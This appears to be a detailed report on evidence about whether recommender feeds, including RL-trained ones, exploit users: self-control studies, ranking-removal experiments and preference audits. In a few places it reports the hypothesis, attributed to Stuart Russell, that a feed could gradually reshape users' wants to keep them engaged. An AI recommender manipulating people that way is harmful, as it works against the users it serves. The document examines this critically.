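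If two people get equally relevant clips and only one regrets the evening, relevance alone doesn't show that a feed serves its user. A recommender that learned only from watch time would probably count an extra hour as a success even if the viewer had lost track of time. The definition of exploitation is meant to cover cases like this.

The survey is weaker evidence about the cause, because participants described their own experience and the researchers didn't assign anyone to a different recommender or a feed without infinite scroll. People with ADHD may lose track of time with games and television too. The press release goes beyond the survey in saying that the algorithms are particularly effective at keeping people with ADHD engaged, because the survey compared people, not algorithms.

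The participants were interested in a fixed limit on videos per session and a clock that stays on the screen. A platform could add both to its interface without changing what its recommender learns.

### Habit or addiction?

Social media addiction isn't a diagnosis in either of the main manuals, the American DSM-5-TR and the World Health Organization's ICD-11, as *Relationships between Depression, Fear of Missing Out and Social Media Addiction* points out. Researchers often use six criteria from the psychologist Mark Griffiths: preoccupation with the activity, use of it to change mood, a need for increasing amounts, withdrawal, conflict with other parts of life, and relapse. Someone can have a strong scrolling habit and meet few of these criteria.

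In a 2025 paper based on more than 1,000 Americans, Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood compared people's own view of their Instagram use with their symptoms. Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its “addictive” nature* (2025) summarises the paper. The first study had 380 participants, according to Nautilus' *You May Not Need to Slow Your Scroll*. About 18% agreed at least somewhat that they were addicted to Instagram, but only about 2% had symptoms that put them at risk of addiction. In the second study, thinking of their use as an addiction made people feel less in control and more inclined to blame themselves.

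Anderson and Wood conclude that most excessive use is habit, and that calling it addiction makes it harder to change. This is a good reason to be careful with the word "addiction", but it doesn't show that the platforms are harmless. On a service with a billion users, 2% is 20 million people. The participants were also adults, while much of the public concern is about teenagers. And even a habit can take up time that people would rather spend elsewhere. Economists have attributed 31% of social media use to self-control problems without claiming that the users are clinically addicted.

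### What regulators and courts had found by late 2026

The American lawsuits rely heavily on the language of addiction, and the plaintiffs' lawyers compared social media to cigarettes. There were about 1,600 plaintiffs, including more than 350 families and 250 school districts, as the Los Angeles trials began, according to a count quoted in Techdirt's *The ‘Social Media Addiction’ Narrative May Be More Harmful Than Social Media*.

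In March 2026, the jury in the first of these trials found Meta and Google negligent and ordered them to pay $6 million in total, according to idw's *Neue Studie*, the German version of the Graz press release. TikTok and Snapchat had already settled with the plaintiff, a young woman. The verdict, which Meta has contested, concerns harm to one person and doesn't establish whether the ranking or the endless scrolling caused it, or whether the ranking was trained by RL.

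The European Commission brought its cases under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on the duties of online platforms. After its February finding against TikTok, the Commission reached a similar one about Instagram and Facebook in July. Both findings consider the interface and the recommender together, unlike the November finding about TikTok's "For You" feed. All the findings are preliminary, so the companies can still respond before any final decision.

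That same month, the Commission's own research service, the Joint Research Centre, published a review of the field, *Addictive online design* (2026). It covers the business model behind such designs, their features, the psychological mechanisms that make them work, and the policies meant to limit them. It also discusses gaps in the evidence and points of debate. One gap is the lack of an experiment that changes a feed's ranking and its interface separately and compares how much each affects the time people later regret.

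## How much of their use would people rather avoid?

Economists have tried to measure the time people would rather not spend on their feeds. They compare how much a person uses a service with how much they would have chosen in advance, and call the gap a self-control problem.

The main estimate comes from a 2020 field experiment in the United States, reported in *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021). The researchers recruited about 2,000 adults through Facebook and Instagram adverts that gave no hint of the study's subject. Participants installed Phone Dashboard, an Android app that checked every five seconds which app was on the screen. The researchers studied Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which together took up 153 minutes of the average participant's day. Their definition of social media use therefore includes web browsing but not TikTok.

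### Payments to use less

A randomly chosen quarter of the participants could earn $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of these apps over three weeks. During those weeks, they used the apps 56 minutes a day less than people without the offer, a reduction of 39%. After the payments stopped, they used the apps 19 minutes a day less over the next three weeks and 12 minutes a day less over the three weeks after that.

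Allcott and colleagues infer that use is habit-forming, meaning that using an app less now makes a person want it less later. They acknowledge that the effect could have lasted for other reasons, such as online friendships lapsing from neglect.

The researchers had announced the payments three weeks in advance. Someone who took the habit into account would have started cutting down early, to make the paid weeks easier. According to the researchers' model, a fully forward-looking person would have used the apps about 16 minutes a day less during those three weeks. The actual drop in the second half of that period was about 2 minutes a day, too small to distinguish from zero. Yet the same people predicted quite accurately that their use would stay lower after the payments ended, so they seem to have known about the habit without acting on it.

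### Limits that people set for themselves

The researchers also gave a random 60% of participants a tool for setting a daily time limit on any app. A new limit took effect only the next day, so people had to choose it in advance. When the time ran out, the app closed. Some people could reopen it immediately, others had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes, and others could not extend the limit at all.

Participants were not paid to set limits, but 89% at some point set one tight enough that it would have reduced their earlier use, and 78% still had one in the last three weeks. Access to the limit-setting tool lowered use of the studied apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants spent about 12 of those minutes on other apps on the same phone, so their total phone screen time fell by only about 10 minutes a day.

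On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks. People who had neither the tool nor the payments underestimated their future use by about 6 minutes a day, even though the researchers had just reminded them of their recent use. Allcott and colleagues conclude that people know they have a self-control problem but slightly underestimate it.

### From 22 minutes a day to 31%

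The 31% figure comes from a model of present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever is tempting at the moment. Suppose that in the morning, Mara judges how much each half-hour of scrolling that evening would be worth to her, compared with going to bed. That evening, temptation adds $1 to the value she places on each half-hour.

| Half-hour | Value to her in the morning | Value to her in the evening |
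|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.00 | $3.00 |
| 2 | $1.00 | $2.00 |
| 3 | −$0.50 | $0.50 |
| 4 | −$1.50 | −$0.50 |

In the morning she would choose to scroll for an hour, but in the evening she scrolls for 90 minutes because the third half-hour now seems worth having. The extra 30 minutes come from her self-control problem, and a one-hour limit set that morning would prevent them. If she expected temptation to add only 25 cents, though, she would predict stopping after an hour anyway and see no need for a limit.

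Allcott and colleagues assume that their tool removed all of this temptation. It cut use by 24.3 minutes a day in the first three weeks, which they take as the direct effect. They then use the payment results to estimate how much habit adds. One extra minute of daily use in a three-week period leads to 0.34 extra minutes in the next period, 0.10 in the one after, 0.03 in the one after that, and so on, about 0.49 in total.

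If temptation disappeared for good, the initial cut of 24.3 minutes would therefore weaken the habit and lead to a further cut of about 12 minutes, then another 6, and so on. The total is

24.3 ÷ (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day

which is 31% of 153 minutes.

### How much depends on the model?

About half of the 31% comes from extrapolating the effect of habit, without which the estimate would be 16%. The effect of the limits shrank slightly over the 12 weeks, to 19 minutes a day in the last week. If habit worked as the model assumes, the effect should have grown as people lost the habit. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people may have lost some motivation to use the limits, or that habits respond differently to limits than to money.

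Other assumptions probably make the estimate too low. Some people overrode their limits, so the tool is unlikely to have removed all temptation. Most of the alternative versions the researchers tried gave higher estimates, as did weighting the sample to resemble American adults.

Participants' own answers provide a rough check. At the start, 42% said they used their phones the right amount. Nearly all the others said they used them too much and would ideally have cut their use by 34% on average. Across the whole sample, that comes to about 20% of phone use.

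People also differ widely around this average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief for the Brookings Institution's Hamilton Project, reports that self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. It recommends tools that let people choose how much help they want, rather than uniform restrictions.

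The brief estimates that this overuse costs Americans $20.3 billion a year, or about 22 cents per user per day. But it also cites estimates that a single platform gives its American users benefits worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year. People can use a service more than they would like and still be much better off with it. The economists note that short video has grown dramatically since 2020, and that their data don't cover anyone under 18.

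### Many people don't want limits

When the experiment began, 34% of participants were not at all interested in setting limits on their apps, and only 23% were moderately or very interested. Even after trying the tool, 42% would not give up any money to keep it. Some were presumably content with how much they used their phones. Others, like Mara, may have underestimated how tempted they would be.

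In their surveys, Allcott and colleagues asked people how much they would ideally use each app and then walked them through setting limits to match, so the 89% who set limits had help. The researchers expect that simply offering the tool would have had a smaller effect.

The limits built into most phones are also easy to dismiss. *SwitchTube* (2026) gives Apple's Screen Time as an example and cites earlier findings that stricter enforcement reduces screen time more. Techno Sapiens' *Are screen time limits backfiring?* describes an experiment in which a low limit reduced use, but warns that people who set their limit at the most they would tolerate may end up using an app more.

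### An estimate for short video

Renjie Bao, an economist at Princeton, used what people paid for short videos to estimate how much of their viewing was unwanted. *Just One More Clip* (Bao, 2025) draws on records from an American app that sells a drama in 80 one-minute episodes. Viewers unlock episodes with tokens, which are cheaper in bulk. By Bao's 2026 figures, the smallest package costs $4.99, or about 62 cents an episode, and the largest $29.99, or about 37 cents.

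Many viewers repeatedly bought small packages. Bao treats each purchase as a sign of how much the buyer then planned to watch. On this basis, paying viewers intended to watch 28 minutes on average but watched 51, or 82% more.

But people may sensibly buy a small package to find out whether they like the series. To allow for this, Bao calculated what buyers would have spent if everyone who bought a $4.99 package at a given stage had bought the $9.99 one instead. Between episodes 40 and 70, they would have saved between 20 cents and $2.62 on average. Before episode 40, when most of the small purchases took place, the larger package would have cost them more. The strongest evidence of a self-control problem therefore covers only about one in six of the purchases in this test, and the 82% figure may partly reflect reasonable caution.

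Bao argues that short clips make self-control harder because temptation lasts longer than a clip. Suppose each minute of watching leaves Mara 5 cents worse off than doing something else, but temptation makes each of the next two minutes seem worth 20 cents more. A one-minute clip seems worth 20 − 5 = 15 cents, so she watches it and then faces the same choice again. A 12-minute video seems worth (2 × 20) − (12 × 5) = −20 cents, so she doesn't start it. She can therefore spend 12 minutes on short clips even though she would have turned down a single video of that length.

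As Bao revised the model, the estimate of how long temptation lasts on average rose from 4.7 minutes in the April 2025 draft to 6.6 minutes that September, and then to 11.2 minutes in the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Short Videos, Big Self-Control Problems* (2026). The gap between intended and actual viewing stayed at 82%. Bao also extends the model to TikTok and estimates the loss to its American users at $10.2 billion a month. But this extension applies results from one paid drama to a free feed, and Bao's slides call it a "fun exercise".

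In *Short-form video platforms drive mobile overuse*, Maarouf, Greene and colleagues (2025) found that short video increases overall phone use, especially among people who previously used their phones less. This finding doesn't establish how much of the extra time people would rather have avoided.

### What happens when people stop altogether

Nearly a third of social media use may be unwanted, but people in the largest experiments felt only slightly better after quitting. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues paid some people to deactivate one of the two platforms for the six weeks before the 2020 American election, while a comparison group deactivated for only the first week. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.041 for Instagram users. An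 improvement of 0.06 would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

The experiments involved 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, according to the libertarian magazine Reason (2025), which saw little evidence in the results that social media hurts its users. The results are weaker evidence against the 31% estimate, because quitting removes the use that people value along with the use they don't. Mara may also wish she had gone to bed half an hour earlier even if staying up didn't make her less happy. Similarly, the payments in the *Digital Addiction* experiment mainly improved concentration and reduced distraction, with no significant effect on happiness or depression.

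A result from Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, is harder to reconcile with the estimate. In a field experiment in *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022), researchers gave some users an incentive to stay off the app for four weeks. Their use did not change significantly afterwards, and they reported worse mental health than the control group. If four weeks off the app does so little to weaken the habit, the calculation that doubles 24 minutes to 48 may not apply to short video.

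### Staying because everyone else does

People can also be stuck with a service without having a self-control problem. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. The researchers asked how much each student would need to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. They then asked what the student would pay, or need to be paid, for all the participating students at the university to give it up together. Some students' answers had real financial consequences, which gave everyone a reason to answer honestly.

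Users wanted an average of $55 to quit TikTok and $47 to quit Instagram if everyone else stayed. But they would pay an average of $24 to have everyone, including themselves, quit TikTok, and $6 for Instagram. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users placed a negative value on having the platform on campus. Among users who wanted a platform gone, 40% on TikTok and 76% on Instagram gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying.

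Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. Only 5% of the same students would have preferred a world without Maps, an app with no social side. College students may feel more pressure than older users to keep up with their friends, so the amounts may not apply to everyone.

Someone in this trap might not set a limit, because using the platform is her best choice as long as her friends are on it. The 31% estimate therefore doesn't capture this kind of unwanted use. The trap also weakens Adam Mosseri's argument that people leave a service they regret using, since leaving while their friends stay can make them worse off. But fear of missing out doesn't require a recommender, and a feed of friends' posts in date order could produce it too.

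### How much of this is due to the recommender?

None of these studies of limits, payments and collective quitting changed how a platform ranks its content. Participants in *Digital Addiction* used the whole product, including their friends' posts, notifications and endless scrolling, so the 31% figure covers the use of all these features together.

Self-control problems also arise without a recommender. The drama in Bao's study runs in a fixed order, so the app doesn't need to predict which episode a viewer would like next. When Allcott and colleagues asked participants what they did too much or too little, social media ranked just behind exercise and saving for retirement. Eating unhealthy food came next, and watching television ranked lower.

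The limits that people chose would have cut their earlier use of Facebook by 20 minutes a day, web browsers by 10, YouTube by 8 and Instagram by 6. People wanted to restrict their browsers more than YouTube or Instagram, although a browser mostly shows whatever its user looks for. Some of that browsing may have been on social media sites, however.

Exploitation could also account for more than 31% of use. If a feed gradually made Mara want to watch more, as Stuart Russell fears, she would choose a higher limit, and the extra time would not count as a self-control problem.

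Allcott and colleagues, in their 2026 brief, distinguish features that people would reject if they chose in advance from features that are simply entertaining, and call for more research on the difference. Researchers could test a recommender this way by randomly giving people either a personalised or an unranked feed, offering both groups the same tool for limiting their use, and comparing how strictly they limit it.

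## What changes when the ranking algorithm is switched off?

Several field experiments have replaced a personalised feed with posts in random or date order. This helps separate the effect of the ranking from that of the rest of the product. None of the experiments also offered people a tool for limiting their use, so they don't directly measure how much of the time that ranking added was time people wanted to spend.

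### Random posts on an Indian app

The largest of these experiments took place on an Indian platform similar to TikTok, with about 200 million monthly users. Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, gives it the pseudonym TipTop. In February 2023, TipTop began showing random posts to about 2 million users, while a control group of about 6 million kept the usual feed. Users had agreed to such tests in the platform's terms but did not know they were taking part in this one.

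TipTop's usual recommender represents each user's tastes as a list of numbers, estimated from past engagement, and ranks posts by how well they match those tastes. For the 2 million users, the company replaced these numbers with random ones close to the average user's. Over time, each of these users saw roughly what an average user would see, whatever their own tastes.

Kalra analysed the first month for 231,814 active users of the Hindi version. The random feed reduced their time on the app by 35%, from almost seven hours in the month to about four and a half. They viewed only 14% fewer posts, down from 247 to 212, so they seem to have spent less time on each post as well.

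Kalra was mainly interested in "toxic" posts, which she identified with Google software that scores how likely a rude or disrespectful comment is to make people leave a discussion. Most of the toxic political posts attacked India's Muslim minority. People with the random feed saw 27% fewer toxic posts, about 14 in the month instead of 19. The number fell by about half among the fifth of users whose feeds had been most toxic beforehand, but rose from 10 to 13 among the fifth whose feeds had been least toxic.

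In her newest abstract, in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Algorithmic Drivers of Online Behaviour* (2026), Kalra attributes the 27% fall mainly to people with a greater interest in toxic posts using the app less. In the 2025 version, the fifth of users with the most toxic feeds viewed 23% fewer posts overall, while the fifth with the least toxic feeds did not view fewer. People with a greater interest in toxic posts also engaged more with the ones they still saw. Across all users, the chance of sharing a toxic post after seeing it rose by 18%, so the number of toxic posts shared fell by only 20%.

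Kalra concludes that existing tastes drive most of this behaviour. She estimates that a 1% cut in exposure to toxic posts reduces sharing of them by only 0.16%. Her survey of more than 8,000 users found no difference in political attitudes after the experiment, and was precise enough to rule out a difference of 5 percentage points.

But her model assumes the feed matched what each user wanted before the experiment began. The average user in the sample had joined in 2022, so the ranking probably had months to shape people's tastes as well as learn them. A month of random posts can show that a taste survives without the ranking, but not how the person acquired it.

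### Date order on Facebook and Instagram

During the 2020 American election, academics and Meta researchers gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a feed in date order for three months. Andrew Guess of Princeton and colleagues published the results in 2023. The Center for Social Media and Politics, one of the research centres behind the project, summarised them in *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023).

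Participants who kept the ranked feed spent 73% more time on Facebook each day than the average American user, and those with the date-order feed spent 37% more. Date order therefore reduced time on Facebook by about 21% (1.37 ÷ 1.73 ≈ 0.79). Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* mistakenly gives the reduction as 73%, which is how much more time the ranked-feed group spent than the average user.

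On Facebook, showing posts in date order cut uncivil content by 43% and increased content from untrustworthy sources by 69%. Each had made up only about 3% of the feed before the change. The researchers found no significant change in how polarised people were on issues, how they felt about the two parties or how much they knew about politics.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports a companion experiment with 23,377 users. Researchers left the ranking algorithm on but cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third. They found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including ideological extremity and belief in false claims.

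The ranked feed in these experiments may not have been typical. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) describes a separate study of browsing records from the 2020 election, which found that changes to Facebook's ranking had reduced visits to low-quality publishers. If those changes were in place during the experiment, participants were comparing date order with a ranking that led to fewer of those visits than usual.

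Almost everyone else still had a ranked feed. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that ranking can influence attitudes indirectly by rewarding certain kinds of posts, which changes what people write. Someone who switches to date order still reads posts by people competing for attention under the ranking.

### Switching X's algorithm on

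In 2023, X let users choose between a ranked feed, "For you", and a chronological feed, "Following". Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues used this choice to run an experiment without the company's help (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). They paid active American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed, so the researchers could test the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

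The table gives the average effects in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Switching from date order to ranking | Switching from ranking to date order |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and dislike of the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low well-being | +0.03 (not significant) | +0.01 (not significant) |

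Among people who had been using date order, 25% of those who switched to the ranked feed considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. Those who switched were also more likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, negatively (41% compared with 33%). Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the shift. These differences are close in size to the smallest that Kalra's survey in India could have detected.

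Switching the algorithm off did not move opinions back. A small sample probably doesn't explain this, because about 3,800 participants started on the ranked feed, compared with about 1,200 on the date-ordered feed.

Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation is that people who go back to date order still follow the accounts the algorithm introduced. Political activists wrote 27% of the posts in the ranked feed, compared with 22% in date order, while news organisations wrote 11% in the ranked feed and 27% in date order. People who switched to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative activists. In date order, their feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

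This would help explain the Facebook and Instagram results, since most participants there had presumably built up their networks under a ranked feed. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers didn't switch the algorithm on and then off again for anyone. People who had chosen date order may also respond differently. They were slightly older, more educated and heavier users of X. Adjusting for these differences did not change the result, but the researchers couldn't adjust for traits such as a desire for control.

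The experiment is good evidence that a deployed feed can change what people think and whom they follow. It is much weaker evidence for Stuart Russell's account, in which a system changes people to make them easier to predict. Partisanship and hostility between the parties didn't rise, and the researchers didn't test whether users became more predictable. A ranker like X's, which scores each post by the immediate response it is likely to get, could shift opinions as a by-product of promoting posts that get likes and replies. Posts in the ranked feed had, on average, nearly five times as many likes as those in the unranked feed.

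### Partisan recommendations on YouTube

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a website that looked like YouTube and controlled what it recommended to nearly 9,000 people in four experiments. Some participants got more partisan suggestions, of the kind that critics say create filter bubbles and rabbit holes. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, and then answered questions about their views. Liu and colleagues found no detectable polarising effect.

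Twenty-three minutes is a short time to change anyone's politics, and the researchers designed the recommendations themselves instead of using a system that learned how to keep each person watching. The result is evidence against the idea that a few partisan videos quickly radicalise ordinary viewers, but we can learn little from it about people who watch every evening for years.

Other researchers audit YouTube from outside, for example by having bots click through its recommendations. Gauthier and colleagues report that earlier work on YouTube and Google's search engine found little evidence of filter bubbles. A bot audit can measure how quickly recommendations narrow or become more extreme, but it can't measure changes in opinion because bots have no opinions. Bots also usually choose videos by a fixed rule, so an audit using them would not detect whether a recommender gradually alters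 what people want to click on.

### Why a fall in use is ambiguous

The fall in use on TipTop could mean that people value personalisation or that the personalised feed was exploiting them, since use would fall in either case when the company switched it off. Kalra favours the first explanation, because personalisation saves people the effort of finding posts they like. This is plausible, and people with the random feed did use the search tool more.

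Suppose Mara spends 60 minutes a day on a ranked feed and 39 minutes on a random one, the same 35% reduction as on TipTop. She might have spent the extra 21 minutes on the ranked feed watching cooking videos she was glad to find, or clips that kept her up after she had meant to go to bed. The platform's logs could look the same in both cases, and a real evening probably contains some of each.

The 35% measures how much use depended on the ranking, including any use that people wanted. Economists attribute a similar share of social media use, 31%, to self-control problems, but that figure measures how much use people would rather have avoided, whether or not the ranking caused it.

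The experiments show that ranking raises use, but also that much use doesn't depend on it, at least in the short run. People on TipTop still spent 65% as much time on a feed that ignored their tastes as on a personalised one. Habit, the interface and the wish to look at something could all contribute to this remaining use. A regulator who turned off personalisation to reduce the total time people spend would leave most of that time in place.

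Researchers can also estimate how much people lose when personalised ranking is removed. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) describes a large field experiment in which Donnelly and colleagues compared personalised rankings with a single list based on bestsellers. They estimated that personalisation produced substantial gains for consumers, though some people gained much more than others. But economists usually calculate such gains from people's choices, on the assumption that those choices serve them. According to the same paper, few studies measure regret as what a user lost by following a recommendation.

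Kalra may have more direct evidence. *Algorithmic Drivers of Behavior on Social Media* (Kalra, 2023), her registered plan for the experiment, lists users' well-being and willingness to pay for personalisation among the outcomes. She collected survey data on mental health at the end of the 11-month experiment, but the 2025 paper leaves the analysis for later work. If people with the random feed felt no worse, or would have paid nothing to get the old feed back, the lost time on the platform would look less valuable. Their answers would be most informative if they were asked when they weren't already tempted to scroll.

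### People move to other apps

Some of the time people stop spending on one feed goes to another. In the Meta study, Instagram users with the date-order feed spent 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube, according to Tech Policy Press. Over the whole study, this was 2.19 extra hours on TikTok and 5.63 on YouTube, or about 1.5 and 4 minutes a day. On TipTop, the people who had seen the most toxic posts reported spending more time on other platforms after they lost their personalised feed.

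This movement makes it harder to detect any harm from ranking. If Mara replaces 20 minutes of Instagram's ranked feed with 20 minutes of TikTok's, a researcher who compares her with an ordinary Instagram user is comparing two ranked feeds. TikTok's feed could cancel any improvement in her mood or sleep from leaving Instagram's. A defender of recommenders could also explain her move as continuing demand for good entertainment, while a critic could explain it as a habit she has carried to another app.

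The fall in use also depends on competition from other apps. People who came to TipTop mainly for greetings did not leave when their feeds became random. Kalra suggests that other apps had little to offer them, because TipTop made it unusually easy to find "good morning" messages and forward them on WhatsApp. Political posts were easier to find elsewhere. A platform with few close rivals might therefore lose few users when it turns its ranking off, even if the ranking had been very valuable or very harmful to them.

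Kalra concludes that rules for a single platform may push harmful content onto other platforms, and that regulation should cover several at once. No experiment has tested this conclusion, because each one changed the feeds of a small share of one company's users.

### Effects that build up over time

The experiments lasted from 23 minutes to about 11 months, while many people have had ranked feeds for a decade. Kalra's usage figures cover only the first month of her experiment. Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic side of the Meta project, said they did not know why attitudes stayed the same. They suggested that three months might be too short, that the platforms had already existed for many years, or that people get information from many other places.

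If real tastes shift gradually, as they do in the simulations, switching the ranking off for a few weeks or months may not restore the old ones. A better test would follow people from their first day on a service, some with a ranked feed and others without. The part of the X experiment that switched the algorithm on comes closest so far, but its participants had already used X for some time.

Light users of TikTok do seem to spend more time on it as the months pass. *When TikTok Time Adds Up* (Gallagher, 2025) summarises a *Washington Post* study of 800 American users. Light users watched for 32 minutes a day at first, 45 after a week, 54 after a month and 71 after five months, while heavy users stayed at around four hours. The recommender may have learned what the light users liked, or they may have formed a habit. Some of the increase could also be a statistical artefact, because people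 who count as light users after a quiet week will tend to watch more later, whatever the app does. The study had no comparison group on an unranked feed, so its figures can't separate these explanations.

The benefits of personalisation may also change over time. *The Economics of Algorithmic Personalization* (Agrawal, Athey and colleagues, 2026) found that the benefits on an educational app were concentrated in users' first weeks and shrank as people used up the content that suited them best. A short trial could therefore overstate a recommender's lasting value, just as it could miss a harm that develops slowly. TikTok has far more content than an educational app, so its users may take longer to run out of videos that suit them.

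A trial can also end before the recommender has finished reacting to it. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a campaign to reduce late-night viewing on a large short-video platform. The platform randomly chose a group of users and, between 1 and 5 a.m., boosted videos of celebrities urging people to go to sleep. These users' late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign week, and their overall use rose by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for several weeks after the videos were gone.

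Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had been showing some of these users too few celebrity videos to gauge how much they liked them. When people responded to the campaign, the system updated on that data and showed them more celebrity videos, which kept them watching.

They describe this as the system correcting its estimate of users' preferences, which is true in one sense. But the company had set out to help people sleep, and the recommender learned from the campaign what would keep them awake. Usage data can't distinguish someone who might be pleased to have discovered a favourite singer that week from someone who had to get up at six and might not be. A ranker that doesn't plan ahead could learn the same thing by retraining on recent clicks.

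### Comparing reinforcement learning with simpler ranking

Most of these trials compare ranking with no ranking, and where the ranking method is public, it isn't RL. TipTop matched posts to users' past engagement and mixed in a few random posts to help it learn. X ranked posts by adding up predicted responses. The published summaries of the 2020 study don't identify the Meta ranking method it tested. YouTube's live recommender uses RL, but Liu and colleagues ran their experiments on their own website.

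To test whether RL is responsible for exploitation, a platform would have to give some users an RL recommender and others a myopic one with the same reward and interface, and measure which group was better off. No published study appears to have done this.

*RecoMind*, by a team at Pinterest, comes closest. The engineers simulated users with an existing model that predicts the immediate response to each video, then trained an RL policy on the simulation. The reward for each video was a weighted sum of the model's predictions, so the RL policy differed from the existing model mainly in also counting responses later in the session.

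In a live A/B test on a video platform, the RL policy raised the number of videos people watched for more than 10 seconds by 15.81%. Session depth, or how far people go in one sitting, rose by 4.71% in sessions with at least 10 interactions. These gains are much larger than the fractions of a percent that Kuaishou reports for return visits, but they measure behaviour within a session.

The engineers call their goal "user satisfaction", but these results all measure viewing. A person may watch a clip for 10 seconds because it is good or because it takes that long to get to the point. *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* has the same weakness. Its planner kept simulated users in a session longer than simpler methods did, and the paper treats the longer sessions as evidence of greater satisfaction.

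Users could be better off with a recommender that plans ahead. *Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences* (2025) gives an example with two equally common types of user, whom the recommender can't tell apart at the start. The first type likes items in category A with probability 0.95, and the second type with probability 0.1. For category B, the probabilities are 0.79 and 0.81. Users leave after the first item they dislike.

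A myopic recommender, which considers only the next item, shows B because the average user likes B 80% of the time and A only about 53%. Users then enjoy an average of 4.0 items before they leave. A recommender that plans ahead shows A, which raises the average to about 9.6. But the first type of user now enjoys 19 items and the second only about 0.1, whereas both enjoy roughly four under the myopic recommender. An A/B test that reported only the average would favour the planner, although half the users enjoy more items without it.

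## Does ranking by engagement show people what they say they want?

A test that measures only viewing doesn't show whether people wanted what they watched, so some researchers have asked users about individual posts in their feeds and compared the answers with what the ranking selected.

The most direct comparison comes from *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, a study of Twitter users that Smitha Milli of Cornell Tech and colleagues conducted in February 2023. They recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten posts in each person's ranked feed, along with the ten most recent posts from accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about every post, with the two sets mixed together in random order.

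The date-order list controls for whom people choose to follow. If Mara follows an angry columnist, his posts can appear in both lists, so any extra anger in the ranked list comes from the ranking. The table shows how the ranked posts differed from the date-order posts, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Ranked posts compared with date order |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
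| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Hostility towards a political group | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wish to see posts like this (all posts) | +0.06 |
| Wish to see posts like this (political posts only) | −0.18 |

The ranked posts made readers feel more of all four emotions in the survey: happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety. Among political posts, anger increased the most. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked posts to leave people happier and less angry, reasoning that good moods bring people back.

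Overall, the ranking matched what people said they wanted slightly better than date order did. For political posts it did worse than date order, picking angrier posts that people were less keen to see. Twitter's own tests had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the service, so time spent was a poor guide to which political posts they said they wanted.

Participants in the audit had to judge posts they might have scrolled past. They were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. Twitter's ranker at the time combined predictions of ten kinds of engagement, so the audit is evidence about ranking by predicted engagement. An RL system could do better or worse.

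### A feed built from users' answers

Milli and colleagues also used the answers to build a third feed. A post scored 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't want more. The new feed contained the ten highest-scoring posts of the roughly twenty. These posts were less angry and less partisan than the ones Twitter had ranked highest, and readers felt happier after reading them.

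But the improvement came almost entirely from removing posts by the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. A feed that gives people what they ask for could therefore show them fewer posts from people they disagree with.

The increase in posts from the reader's own side may be avoidable. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile posts, hostility fell sharply without that increase. They also had only about twenty posts per person to rank, half of them chosen by the engagement ranking, so there may have been few civil posts from the other side to promote. The increase may also be specific to politics. Milli and colleagues cite research on Facebook in which ranking by stated preference reduced the share of posts from people of the user's own race or religion, while engagement ranking increased it.

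### Posts that people argue with

An August 2026 study of X suggests one way a ranker comes to select posts that people dislike. Petrova (2026) reported in *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* that X's feed favoured posts that clashed with users' personal values, more strongly for left-leaning users. According to 凤凰网's *斯坦福大学研究：X平台算法会优先推送“煽动愤怒情绪”的内容* (2026), a Chinese news report, researchers from Stanford and elsewhere used a browser extension to collect the "For You" and "Following" feeds of 715 American users, and had the users fill in a questionnaire based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values.

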